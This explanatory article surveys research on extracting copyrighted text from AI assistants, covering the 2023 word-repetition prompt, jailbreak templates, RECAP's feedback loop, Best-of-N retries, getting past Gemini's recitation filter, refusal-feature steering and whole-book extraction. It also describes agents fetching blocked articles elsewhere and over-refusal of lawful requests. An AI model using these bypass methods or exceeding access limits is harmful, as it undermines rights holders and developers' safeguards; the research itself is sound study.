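# How AI assistants get around copyright limits, and what evaluations have found

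## What limits on copyright do assistants work under?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer requests in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical model that its developer trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it copyrighted. Developers have taken steps to stop assistants from reproducing novels, songs and newspaper articles at length, and these steps work some of the time. Researchers have still obtained long passages from commercial assistants, and in a few cases nearly complete books. Some of these results took hundreds of attempts, but a plain request was enough for others.

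### What copyright covers

Copyright gives the author of an original work, or whoever has acquired the rights, control over copying it, distributing it, adapting it and performing it in public. It covers expression, meaning the particular words and their order. It does not cover facts or ideas, so anyone may report what a newspaper investigation found or summarize a novel's plot in a paragraph. Copyright also expires. In the United States, books, poems and song lyrics published before 1931 are now in the public domain, so anyone may print them.

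Most countries also let people quote a little of a protected work for criticism, reporting or teaching. In the United States, the defense of fair use permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges decide case by case, based on factors such as how much the copier took and whether the copy competes with the original, so no set number of words is always safe.

Copyright reserves to the owner the right to copy a work and deliver it to others, and an assistant that prints the full lyrics of a current hit does both. Infringement in American law does not require intent, and the words on the screen are a copy whether they came from a stored file or from a model's predictions. The term reproduction covers any output that copies a protected work, whether the model draws on its training, a web page it has just read, or the user's own message. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies”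 in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. Most challenge the use of protected works in training, but a growing number concern the models' output.

### Why a model can recite

A language model processes text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. In training, the developer's software feeds the model text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to slightly raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Most passages appear only once or twice, and the model learns little from them except general patterns of grammar, fact and style. But some passages appear hundreds of times, such as the opening of a famous novel or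 the lyrics of a hit song, which fan sites copy from one another. Each repetition raises the probabilities of the same tokens, until the model may give each correct next token a probability close to 1.

Researchers use "memorization" to mean the storing of specific training text in a model's weights in a form that someone can recover. Lemley and Cooper think the word is unfortunate because it suggests a student preparing for an exam. The weights hold statistical relationships, not text laid out like database records. Extraction means getting a model to output memorized training text word for word or nearly so. It works for some texts but fails for most, because models memorize only portions of their training data, "far from all" of it (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Extracting books from production language models*).

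This has happened to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, with one of its own texts. Late in 2025 Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that was not in the instructions it was given at the start of the conversation. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *Claude's new constitution* that Amanda Askell of Anthropic quickly confirmed that the company had used the document in training.

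If a model draws each token at random according to the probabilities it has assigned, its chance of reciting a passage exactly is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens. When every token has the same probability *p*, the chance of reciting *n* tokens exactly is *p* to the power *n*. A 50-token passage would therefore come out exactly about 60 percent of the time if *p* is 0.99, and about half of one percent of the time if *p* is 0.9.

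| Probability of each true token | 50 tokens (some 37 words) exact | 500 tokens (some 375 words) exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 95% | 61% |
| 0.99 | 60% | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | effectively never |
| 0.5 | about 1 in a quadrillion | effectively never |

In real passages, the probability varies from token to token. Most tokens in a memorized sentence may have probabilities near 1, but a single unusual word with a probability of 0.01 limits the whole passage to at most a 1 percent chance of appearing. Many systems raise the odds by favoring the most likely token instead of sampling strictly by the probabilities. If the correct token is always the most likely one, a passage whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 can appear as reliably as one whose tokens are at 0.99. Repeated requests also raise the odds. A passage with a 0.5 percent chance per try has roughly a 64 percent chance of appearing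 at least once in 200 tries. Lemley and Cooper's title refers to this difficulty. A model may or may not output a given work on a given occasion, and copyright law has not had to deal with that sort of "copy" before.

A model that gets one token wrong while reciting a text often returns to the original, because the surrounding words still make the original continuation likely. Studies of long outputs therefore tend to count near-verbatim text, which matches the original except for small differences such as a changed word or punctuation mark.

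For short passages, the usual minimum for claiming extraction is 50 tokens. In the standard test, as Ahmed and colleagues describe it, a researcher takes 100 tokens of known training text and gives the model the first 50, called the prefix, to continue. The test counts a success only if the model produces the other 50 exactly. Academic papers and the reports that developers release with new models both use this test.

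The last row of the table suggests why a threshold of around 50 tokens makes sense. Even if a model gave every token of an unfamiliar passage a probability of 0.5, which is generous for prose it has never seen, it would produce 50 in a row only about once in a quadrillion tries. A match that long is therefore good evidence that the model was trained on the text, whereas a match of five or ten tokens may be a stock phrase. The evidence is weaker for predictable text, such as a run of consecutive numbers. A threshold of 40 or 60 would work about as well, but a shared number lets researchers compare results. The threshold is not a legal limit, since 50 tokens, or about 37 words, may be a lawful quotation from a long biography but most of a short poem.

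### The layers of protection

A developer can act at several points between the training text and the user's screen. The earliest is the choice of training data. A model cannot memorize a book that is entirely absent from its training data, and developers can also remove duplicate copies so that repetition doesn't reinforce any passage. Developers exclude less copyrighted material than they could, partly by choice. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the leading companies argue in court that they need this material to produce competitive models and that using it is fair use. Excluding a popular book completely is also hard, because reviews, fan sites and pirated copies scatter pieces of it across the web.

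The next limit is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model further on examples of requests and suitable answers until it routinely declines certain requests. This changes what the model tends to output when someone asks for a chapter of a novel, but it generally doesn't remove the chapter from the weights.

The developer can also give the model written instructions in a system prompt, a text placed before the user's first message that the model reads along with the rest of the conversation. The company can change this text overnight without retraining the model, but it applies only to the products that include it. The system prompts that Anthropic publishes are for its website and phone apps, and programmers who use its models through the programming interface (API) write separate instructions.

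An output filter is software outside the model that checks the model's text and blocks it or cuts it short. It can compare the text with known works and stop a match, regardless of how the user got the model to produce it. In 2025, Google's documentation for developers who build on Gemini listed "recitation" among the reasons a response may end early.

Assistants that can browse also need limits on which web pages their tools may read. Website owners set some of these limits through paywalls and files that list the pages automated visitors should not access. Developers set others by programming their tools to respect those restrictions or avoid certain sites. These limits apply to text that the model may never have memorized.

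Someone using a company's own app meets most of these layers, but other users meet fewer. Ahmed and colleagues worked through the companies' APIs, so their results reflect refusal training and filters but are little evidence about the instructions in the consumer apps. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the maker's filters and system prompt then no longer apply. The remaining limits are the choice of training data and any tendency the model has to refuse, and whoever downloads it is free to retrain it.

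### What the developers' published rules require

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's "formal framework for model behavior." The October 27, 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* requires the assistant to respect creators and their intellectual property rights while still trying to be helpful. This rule has "root" authority, the highest of five levels. Root-level rules apply in every conversation, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, so neither a business that builds on the model nor a user can waive this one.

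OpenAI illustrates its rule with two sample exchanges. In one, a user asks for the lyrics of a song still under copyright. In the approved reply, the assistant declines to give the full lyrics and offers an analysis of the song's themes. In the other, a user asks to see a paywalled news article from 2020. In the approved reply, the assistant declines to bypass the paywall and asks what the user wants to know. OpenAI doesn't say how many words a model may quote, but since the assistant declines to give the *full* lyrics, a line or two may well be allowed.

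Under a separate rule, the assistant should carry out limited requests to translate, summarize or correct text that the user supplies, even if the result would otherwise be off limits. It should assume that the user has the right to share the text. OpenAI reasons that a reworked version adds little risk of harm when the user already has the original. The text has to be in the message itself, not just identified by a title or web address, and the assistant should not fill in missing parts. OpenAI wrote this rule for restricted and sensitive material generally, but the remark about the user's rights suggests that it had copyright in mind too.

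The wording above is more than a year old, and OpenAI has revised the document since. OpenAI listed no change to the copyright rule in its notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 updates, though both notes mention small edits without listing them. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of such announcements, records another update on October 29, 2026, which covered oversight, memory and personalization, among other subjects.

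Anthropic guides Claude with a "constitution" and with system prompts. The constitution is the text that Weiss extracted, which the company published in full on January 21, 2026. It runs to more than 35,000 tokens and concerns the model's core values. The system prompts contain much more specific rules. The strictest published prompt came with Claude Fable 5.1, then the company's most capable generally available model. The prompt, dated September 1, 2026, forbids the model to copy out lyrics, poetry or extracts from books and articles, "in whole or in part" (Anthropic, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026, the German edition of a page that gives the prompt in English).

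Several of its clauses seem aimed at particular workarounds. The ban also covers a song's last lines or chorus, a melody written out note by note, and lines that a user pastes in one at a time and describes as their own song. After declining a request, the model should decline narrower or reworded versions for the rest of the conversation and offer to describe or analyze the work instead. The model may reproduce lyrics and poems first published before 1929, but it should judge the date from its own knowledge, whatever the user says, and decline if unsure. A companion paragraph applies similar limits to drawings of protected characters and designs, including drawings the model makes by writing code.

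These instructions go further than copyright law. The prompt's general rule forbids even the short quotations that the law can allow. The 1929 cutoff is two years behind the American public domain. The exception names only lyrics and poems, so read literally, the prompt forbids reproducing a page of Jane Austen. Declining such lawful requests is called over-refusal, and a developer that fears lawsuits has reason to accept some of it. Anthropic's position on pasted text is also stricter than OpenAI's, at least for songs. OpenAI's models are supposed to presume that the user has the rights, while Fable 5.1 is supposed to disregard the user's claim to have written the lines.

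Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the prompt with the one for Fable 5 and found that the paragraph on lyrics was new. Anthropic had added it within days of news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing the company over training on lyrics. He doubts that this was a coincidence, though Anthropic has not given its reasons there. Willison also found that the published prompt is incomplete. When he asked Fable 5.1 about a tool the prompt doesn't mention, the model described further instructions that Anthropic adds for particular features, including guidelines on web search and citation. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but if this account is right, some of the rules on quoting web pages are not public.

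The rules also differ between models from the same company. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), from the Indonesian edition of the same documentation, gives a prompt dated November 9, 2026 that has no paragraph on lyrics or book passages. The prompt's stated default is to help, and to decline only where helping would create a concrete risk of serious harm. Opus 5 may still refuse to print a song because of its training. Both prompts list an "ip_reminder" (presumably for intellectual property) among the warnings that Anthropic may send the model during a conversation, when a classifier (a small program that sorts text by type) fires or some other condition is met. Such a reminder is weaker than an output filter because it leaves the decision to the model.

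The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids users to generate or distribute content that violates other people's intellectual property rights. It does not specify how Gemini should respond to requests for such content.

All of these documents describe intended behavior. Whether a model behaves that way is a matter for testing.

### Four things that people call evasion

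People speak of assistants "getting around" copyright limits in four quite different situations, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

In the most familiar case, the user evades the limit with a jailbreak, a prompt worded or disguised to get past a model's refusal. The model has memorized a text but normally declines to output it. When Ahmed and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 in August and September 2025, both models declined direct requests to continue the opening of a book, and the team needed a jailbreak to go further. Better refusal training or a good output filter would make such jailbreaks harder.

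Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can weaken its refusals. Some developers sell this as a service to customers who want a model suited to their own work. Because models learn to refuse through training, more training can make them refuse less while the memorized text stays in the weights. Someone who then asks for the text in plain words may get it.

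An agent, which is a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a file system over several steps, can obtain copyrighted text it hasn't memorized. If a user asks for an article and the publisher's page blocks the agent, the agent may look for the same text elsewhere. The user may not have asked the agent to get around the block, or known that the page was blocked. Training a model to refuse to recite memorized text does little to prevent this, because the agent gets the text from the web.

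In the remaining case, the assistant complies with a plain request. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, continued the text of the books that Ahmed and colleagues tried, with no jailbreak. Whatever the companies' policies were, no working limit blocked these requests, at least for those books at the time, so "evasion" overstates what happened. The researchers caution that they tested each product under different settings and are not ranking the companies by overall risk. The difference between a plain request and a jailbreak may still matter in court, since Lemley and Cooper expect judges to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward.

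## Which kinds of prompt get past a refusal?

A model refuses most reliably when a request resembles the examples in its refusal training, and a jailbreak makes the request look different from those examples. The best-known early case didn't look like a request for protected text.

### The repetition prompt of 2023

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT several thousand random snippets of web text to repeat and continue. Only 0.02 percent of the 50 million tokens it produced fell within a run of 50 that matched the web text used for comparison, so it appeared to have memorized almost nothing. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model, the figure was about 0.85 percent. If the two underlying models were as similar as the team presumed, ChatGPT's chat training had hidden memorized text without removing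 it.

Chat training obstructs extraction in two ways. A chat model treats the user's message as a turn in a conversation, so it tends to reply to a passage that an ordinary language model would continue. The developer may also have trained it to decline extraction requests. Nasr and colleagues avoided both obstacles by asking the model to repeat a single word endlessly. It did so several hundred times and then drifted into other text, which was often nonsense but occasionally an exact copy of training data. Their explanation is that the model had reverted to its original task of predicting web text. A page filled with one word looks nothing like the conversations used in chat training, which may be why the model stopped behaving as that training had taught it to.

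For about $200 in queries, the team recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, including paragraphs from novels and complete poems. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with a nine-terabyte collection of public web text. But the method was no use for retrieving a particular book, because the user had little control over the output. The longest passage, at over 4,000 characters, was a website's terms of service. Open models still produce a lot of similar material when the prompt isn't aimed at a specific work. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) lists coding exercises and wiki pages among the typical matches from the open model OLMo 3.

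Nasr and colleagues also took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and gave ChatGPT each one without its last 50 tokens. The model supplied the missing tokens exactly only 3.5 percent of the time, although it had already produced all of the passages. The standard prefix test would have missed nearly all of them, so a failed extraction is weak evidence that a model has not memorized a text.

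The team told OpenAI about the trick on August 30, 2023, and published 90 days later. By then it had largely stopped working. According to 404 Media, a reporter who tried it got a refusal (*Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*), and ChatGPT soon began flagging such requests as a breach of its rules (*Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*). In a companion post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers point out that OpenAI had blocked this exploit without fixing the underlying vulnerability. The model still held the memorized text, and a very different prompt might extract it.

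### Titles, prefixes and stock jailbreaks

The simplest approach is to name the work and ask for its text. A famous title is a good cue because it often appears with the text in training data. But this is also the request developers are most likely to have trained the model to refuse.

Giving the model a text's real opening words as a prefix helps in two ways. It recreates the context in which the model learned the words that follow, which is where the model is most likely to produce them. A passage with no question or instruction also looks less like a request that the model should decline. The New York Times used prompts of this kind to gather evidence for its suit against OpenAI.

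A jailbreak template is a ready-made text, usually copied from the internet, that the user wraps around an ordinary request. Many set up a role or a fictional situation. Templates work when the model follows the surrounding instructions and no longer treats the enclosed request as one to refuse.

In *SHIELD*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the three approaches on eight models of the time. They asked by title for the first 100 words of 50 copyrighted bestsellers and for the lyrics of the 100 most-streamed songs on Spotify. For the prefix test, they supplied the first 50 words of each text. For the jailbreak test, they combined the title requests with 76 existing jailbreak templates. The table gives some of their results. Each cell shows the share of requests refused, then the average length of the longest unbroken match with the original (apparently in words), then the longest match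 in any answer.

| Model and texts | Title | Prefix | Jailbreak templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, books | 100%; 2.3; 8 | 50%; 3.0; 33 | 97%; 2.8; 128 |
| GPT-4o, books | 98%; 2.0; 17 | 0%; 8.7; 119 | 91%; 2.9; 169 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, books | 18%; 17.8; 114 | 2%; 4.0; 23 | 81%; 4.9; 100 |
| GPT-4o, lyrics | 100%; 1.7; 5 | 17%; 4.3; 42 | 92%; 2.3; 208 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, lyrics | 95%; 1.8; 5 | 1%; 8.2; 45 | 77%; 8.8; 314 |

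GPT-4o refused nearly every request for a book by title, but it refused none of the prompts that gave only a prefix from the same books. Its refusals evidently depended on the form of the request as well as on the work. Refusals also didn't always depend on copyright. Claude 3 Haiku refused three quarters of the requests for bestsellers that are in the public domain in most countries.

The templates did poorly on average, and sometimes they led to more refusals. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 18 percent of plain requests for books but 81 percent of the same requests inside a template. Liu and colleagues suggest that the templates' writers had other kinds of forbidden content in mind, that developers had trained their models against well-known templates, and that the extra instructions confused the models. Yet the longest matches were very long. One template got a matching run of 128 from Claude 3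 Haiku, which had refused every plain request for a book.

An average hides this because most of the attempts fail. If each of the 76 templates was tried once on each of the 50 books, a model gave 3,800 answers. If 3,799 of those answers shared a run of two words with the book and one shared a run of 128, the average would be 2.03, barely different from that of a model that never leaked anything. The average measures what a user can expect from picking a template at random and trying it once. But users can keep trying, and anyone who finds a template that works can reuse it and pass it on.

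The maximum is also flawed, because it tends to rise with the number of attempts. Each model had 50 chances to copy from a book with the title requests and up to 3,800 with the templates, so some of the jump from 8 to 128 may come from the extra attempts rather than the templates. The probability that a user gets a long match within a set number of attempts would be more informative. Researchers extracting whole books later used repeated attempts deliberately, trying many random variations of one prompt.

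### Correcting the model's attempts

The SHIELD test gave the model one chance to answer each prompt. *RECAP* (Duarte, Li and colleagues, October 2025) let the model try again after criticism. The RECAP system needs a copy of the real book, so it suits an author who wants evidence of memorization much better than a reader who wants to read the book for free.

The system has a language model divide the book into scenes. For each scene, the model summarizes the events in detail and in their original order, lists the characters, and copies the first sentence. The model under test then receives these notes with a request to recall the passage. Duarte and colleagues presented the task as a test of recall because this led to fewer refusals than demanding the text.

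Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judges whether the answer is a refusal or a real attempt. After a refusal, the jailbreak module sends the same notes again in a fixed prompt that presents the task as simulating software. After a real attempt, GPT-4.1 compares the answer with the true passage and reports invented events, omissions and errors. Its instructions forbid it to quote the passage or reveal the correct wording. The tested model uses this report to try again, for up to five rounds or until its score stops improving.

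Duarte and colleagues print one example in full, a scene from Jules Verne's public-domain novel *Around the World in Eighty Days*. The model's first attempt reproduced the beginning and end almost perfectly but skipped the long conversation in the middle. The report listed an exchange about place and continent and reflections on a short stay in Paris as missing. On the next attempt, the model restored nearly all of the conversation, including exact times of day and the names of two railway stations that were not in the report. Each token depends on those before it, so an early mistake can make a model miss a passage it has memorized. A hint that something is missing probably helps the model return to that passage.

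The test collection had 35 books. Fifteen were in the public domain and 15 were copyrighted bestsellers, including four Harry Potter novels, *The Hobbit* and *The Da Vinci Code*. The other five came out in 2025, after the models' training data ended, and served as a negative control to check how often the method finds memorization where there can be none. Duarte and colleagues scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Identical texts score 1, and even unrelated English passages score above 0 because they share common words.

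The table gives the average scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Method | Public-domain books | Copyrighted books |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 0.133 | 0.088 |
| Scene notes, one attempt | 0.393 | 0.258 |
| Scene notes and jailbreak | 0.509 | 0.366 |
| Full system with feedback | 0.621 | 0.460 |

On copyrighted books, the full system scored 78 percent higher than the best earlier method, which made a single attempt from notes. The jailbreak contributed slightly more than half of that gain, and the feedback contributed the rest. Feedback made no difference to almost half the passages it was tried on, and most of the improvement in the others came in the first round. The gap between the two methods was far larger for some books. From the first Harry Potter novel, Claude 3.7 produced about 3,000 passages of 40 tokens with at most five mismatches each, compared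 with 75 using the best earlier method. This criterion is a little looser than the usual 50 exact tokens, but every model still produced hundreds of passages when Duarte and colleagues allowed no mismatches. Running the system on that novel with DeepSeek-V3 cost about two dollars.

The models differed widely in how often they refused a prefix. Claude 3.7 refused 96.2 percent of these prompts and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 85.2 percent, while GPT-4.1 refused 2.9 percent and DeepSeek-V3 refused 1.6 percent. Models that refused less often did not necessarily reproduce more of a book. GPT-4.1 scored 0.179 on copyrighted books with this method, so it mostly wrote text that wasn't in the book. Claude 3.7 refused the most prefixes but reached the highest score on copyrighted books under the full system, about 0.62, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4.1. (An appendix to the paper gives these two scores in the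 opposite order, apparently by mistake.) Other studies rank the models differently, partly because they measure different things.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the exception. The jailbreak module overcame more than 75 percent of every model's refusals, but Gemini's score on copyrighted books stayed at 0.21. Duarte and colleagues attribute this to an output filter, which can block the text even after a jailbreak has got the model to write it. They inferred the filter from the scores and did not observe it directly, but other evidence is consistent with it, including the mention of recitation in Google's documentation. Gemini also scored only 0.26 on public-domain books, which would make sense if the filter matches known text regardless of copyright. It seems less likely that Gemini had simply memorized less, because Ahmed and colleagues got the same model to continue the text of books without a jailbreak.

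None of the tests in this section used a model released in the second half of 2026. Duarte and colleagues expected that later training might weaken their fixed jailbreak prompt. Anthropic instructs Claude Fable 5.1 to keep declining reworded requests. If the model follows that instruction, a second jailbreak prompt in the same conversation should also fail. But the instruction covers Anthropic's own apps, and RECAP used the programming interfaces.

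### Could the hints have supplied the text?

A system that reads the real book and then gives the model hints might be giving it the text it is supposed to recall. Cooper, one of the researchers behind the 2023 ChatGPT experiment, gives an extreme example in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). If a user pastes in a sentence and asks a chatbot to repeat it, the chatbot will do so whether or not it has memorized the sentence. A detailed summary that follows the original order of events can also leak text, though less obviously. Cooper was objecting to a study on fine-tuning, not RECAP, but RECAP's scene notes have much the same form.

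To check whether a prompt has extracted memorized text, researchers can run the same procedure on text that the model cannot have seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used a published method, which searches for a prompt that produces a chosen sentence, to get a famous hockey quotation out of Llama 2 13B. The method worked just as well for a basketball player's remark from the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. Success with the hockey quotation therefore didn't prove that the model had memorized it, though it may well have.

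RECAP's hints don't seem to be enough on their own to reconstruct 40 tokens of near-verbatim prose. Duarte and colleagues ran the whole system, including the notes and feedback, on the five books from 2025. No model produced more than one matching passage from any of them, compared with thousands from some of the older books. If the hints were enough, the new books should also have yielded many matches. The researchers repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public and includes a large collection of public-domain books, and found the same pattern.

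Duarte and colleagues recognize that the control leaves open whether a model that has partly memorized a book might complete it from hints that would be useless for a book it was not trained on. They used another model, gpt-5-mini, to check whether the notes and reports for the first Harry Potter novel were detailed enough to provide such hints. It flagged 6.2 percent of the notes and 4.0 percent of the reports. Even if a tenth of the roughly 3,000 passages were discarded, more than 2,500 would remain. This is weaker evidence than the control, because it relies on one model's assessment of material for one book. The control's five new novels are also a loose match for some of the most quoted books in the world, and Cooper and colleagues want the unseen texts to resemble the tested ones as closely as possible.

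The passage counts are more trustworthy than the average ROUGE-L scores. The tested model is told to begin with the true first sentence, and the notes supply names and events, so part of every ROUGE-L score comes from the prompt. The passage counts require a 40-token match, which takes much more than the prompt supplies.

### What a refusal is inside a model

All of this suggests that refusing to reproduce a text and remembering it are separate processes. A study of a model's internal workings supports that view. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers search these for features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a particular subject or behavior. They can strengthen or weaken a feature while the model writes and see what changes, a technique called steering.

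Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. A crosscoder learns one catalog of features for two models from their activations. Theirs reserved part of the catalog for features found in only one model. They found a feature exclusive to GPT-OSS-20B that was associated with declining to reproduce lyrics and other creative works, although they were not looking for anything related to copyright.

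Claude Opus 4.1 rated the model's answers to 30 prompts at each strength of the feature. Weakening the feature made GPT-OSS-20B refuse less and try to supply the text. Strengthening it made the model treat harmless requests as copyright problems, and it even declined to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Steering the corresponding feature in the DeepSeek model had almost no effect.

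If refusal depends on a signal of this kind, a prompt might avoid refusal by not triggering the signal. That would fit GPT-4o's behavior in the SHIELD test, where it refused prompts that used titles but not prompts that used prefixes. This is only a guess, since Jiralerspong and Bricken studied a different model and did not test jailbreaks.

With the feature weakened, GPT-OSS-20B produced mostly wrong text. It invented a set of Taylor Swift lyrics and made errors in "Bohemian Rhapsody". When asked for the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, it offered to write something in the same style. Its answers also became much less coherent as the steering grew stronger, so the intervention may have damaged the model's recall as well as weakening its refusals. Alternatively, the model may have memorized little of these works in the first place. Smaller models tend to memorize less, and RECAP extracted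 more than 2,000 passages of the Harry Potter novel from GPT-4.1 but fewer than 100 from the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini.

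## How were whole books extracted from commercial chatbots?

RECAP counted matches of only 40 tokens, or about 30 words, and it needed a copy of the book to get them. Recovering a whole book in order from only its opening words is much harder, because the model has to follow the text for tens of thousands of words, and one early mistake can make everything after it wrong.

### A complete novel from an open-weight model

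In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues extracted a whole book from Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024. They first measured how much of each book a model had memorized by applying the standard 50-token prefix test to overlapping stretches of the whole text. For each stretch, they used the model's own probabilities to calculate its chance of passing, and counted the passage as memorized if that chance was at least one in 1,000. They call the share of a book's characters in these passages its extraction coverage.

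The team tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models. All the books came from Books3, a pirated download of about 200,000 books that Meta used in training. The researchers drew half at random and chose the rest to include famous titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. Most books had coverage below 2 percent in Llama 3.1 70B, but the first Harry Potter novel had about 96 percent, and the model had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the suit against Meta, was below 0.4 percent in every model.

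An average over many books hides how much memorization varies between them. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from Books3, and defendants in copyright suits have cited similarly low rates to call memorization a rare bug. Lemley, who also worked on this study, had expected one or two percent and was surprised at how much the results varied, according to Understanding AI's *Meta’s Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* (2025).

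Even when coverage is high, collecting the passages this way requires having half of the book already, since the researcher has to supply all the prefixes, and some passages would need around 1,000 tries each. So Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues also tried a single continuous run. They gave Llama the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, let it write a short stretch, added that stretch to the prompt and asked for the next. When the prompt grew too long, they dropped the oldest text from it, so the model was soon working entirely from its own output.

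The researchers generated each stretch of text with beam search, which follows several possible continuations at once and keeps the most probable one overall. Beam search involves no chance, so repeating the run with the same setup produces the same text. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so the researchers inserted the next chapter heading to keep it going. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

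The researchers call this an extreme case, and it didn't show what a commercial chatbot would do. Their Llama was a base model, which Meta had trained to continue text but not to hold a conversation or decline requests. They ran it on their own machines with no output filter, and could see its probabilities and choose beam search. A customer who reaches Claude or GPT through an API has almost none of that control. The Llama experiment couldn't show whether the commercial models had memorized just as much but had safeguards that blocked its output, or had memorized far less.

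### From one sentence to a book

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four production models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. Eleven of the books were still under copyright in the United States, and the team added a new novel as a negative control. They mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, which was sensible for testing whether extraction is possible at all but makes the books a poor sample of literature in general.

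Each attempt began with a test. The researchers split the first sentence or two of a book in two, gave the model the first part, and told it to continue word for word. The model passed if a single unbroken run of words in its answer matched at least 60 percent of the withheld part. The researchers treated a pass only as a reason to continue, not as extraction.

They then repeatedly asked the model to continue. Each request included the conversation so far, so the model continued from its own last answer. The researchers supplied no more of the book, and none of the plot notes or corrections that RECAP uses. They stopped when the model refused, when it signaled the end of the book, when the API returned an error, or when they reached a set number of requests, usually a few hundred. Finally, they joined the answers and compared them with the real text.

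Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 passed the opening test with no jailbreak. In early trials, however, Gemini's API stopped returning text after a number of requests and pointed to Google's documentation on the recitation of copyrighted material. This is more direct evidence of an output filter than the low scores from which the RECAP researchers had inferred one. Ahmed and colleagues got past it by adjusting their requests and settings, so "no jailbreak" is accurate for the opening test but slightly overstates how easily the whole procedure worked. Grok refused only once in the main runs. 23 requests into *1984*, it declined to go on with the text and offered to continue the story in a way that respected the original.

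Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 declined the opening request, and for these two models the team turned to a jailbreak called Best-of-N.

### Why retrying works

Hughes and colleagues published the Best-of-N method in 2024. A program makes random changes to a request, such as changing capitalization or shuffling words, and sends up to N versions, one after another, until the model complies. Ahmed and colleagues changed only the instruction, left the book's opening words intact, and allowed up to 10,000 tries per book.

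The method works because a refusal is a trained tendency and not a fixed rule. Small changes in wording shift the probabilities of the model's first few tokens, and occasionally they shift them enough that the model starts to comply. Suppose each version has the same small chance *q* of getting through, independently of the others. One version fails with probability 1 − *q*, and all N fail with probability (1 − *q*) to the power N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

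1 − (1 − *q*)^N.

The table takes *q* to be one in 500.

| Number of tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 258 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 86% |
| 5,000 | over 99.99% |

A model that refuses 499 out of 500 requests would look almost perfectly safe in a test that asked it about each book once, but a program that kept trying would nearly always get it to comply. Ahmed and colleagues found that thousands of tries cost very little. For the first Harry Potter novel, Claude complied after 258 tries and GPT-4.1 after 5,179.

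Two counts are too few to show that GPT-4.1 was 20 times as hard to jailbreak. If the formula held exactly, a first success on try 258 would be unsurprising for any *q* between about one in 70 and one in 10,000. The range for GPT-4.1 is just as wide, and the two ranges overlap.

The formula also assumes that the tries were independent, which they probably were not. Claude produced its best opening on the sixth version for six of the 12 books on which the jailbreak worked, and on the 23rd version for three more. Independent tries would be unlikely to match so often. The program could replay the same sequence of random changes, so the same garbled instruction probably worked for several books. A user who has found such an instruction can start with it next time and skip the search.

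GPT-4.1's results varied more from book to book. It passed the opening test within 24 tries for *The Hobbit* and the two public-domain books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but took 9,949 tries for *The Hunger Games*. It never passed for *The Da Vinci Code* or *Catch-22*. If a model has not memorized a book's opening, *q* is effectively zero and retrying will not help. A failure after thousands of tries may therefore mean either that the model consistently refuses or that it has no memorized text to extract.

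### Counting what came out

Long recitations contain small errors, so an exact comparison of the whole output with the book would always fail. Counting every shared word would be just as useless, since any two English novels share thousands. Ahmed and colleagues devised near-verbatim recall (nv-recall) to count only long passages that follow the original closely. After removing differences in capital letters and punctuation style, their program works as follows:

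1. It finds the longest run of words that the book and the output share, then searches again in the text on either side of that run, and so on. This gives a series of matching blocks in the same order in both texts.
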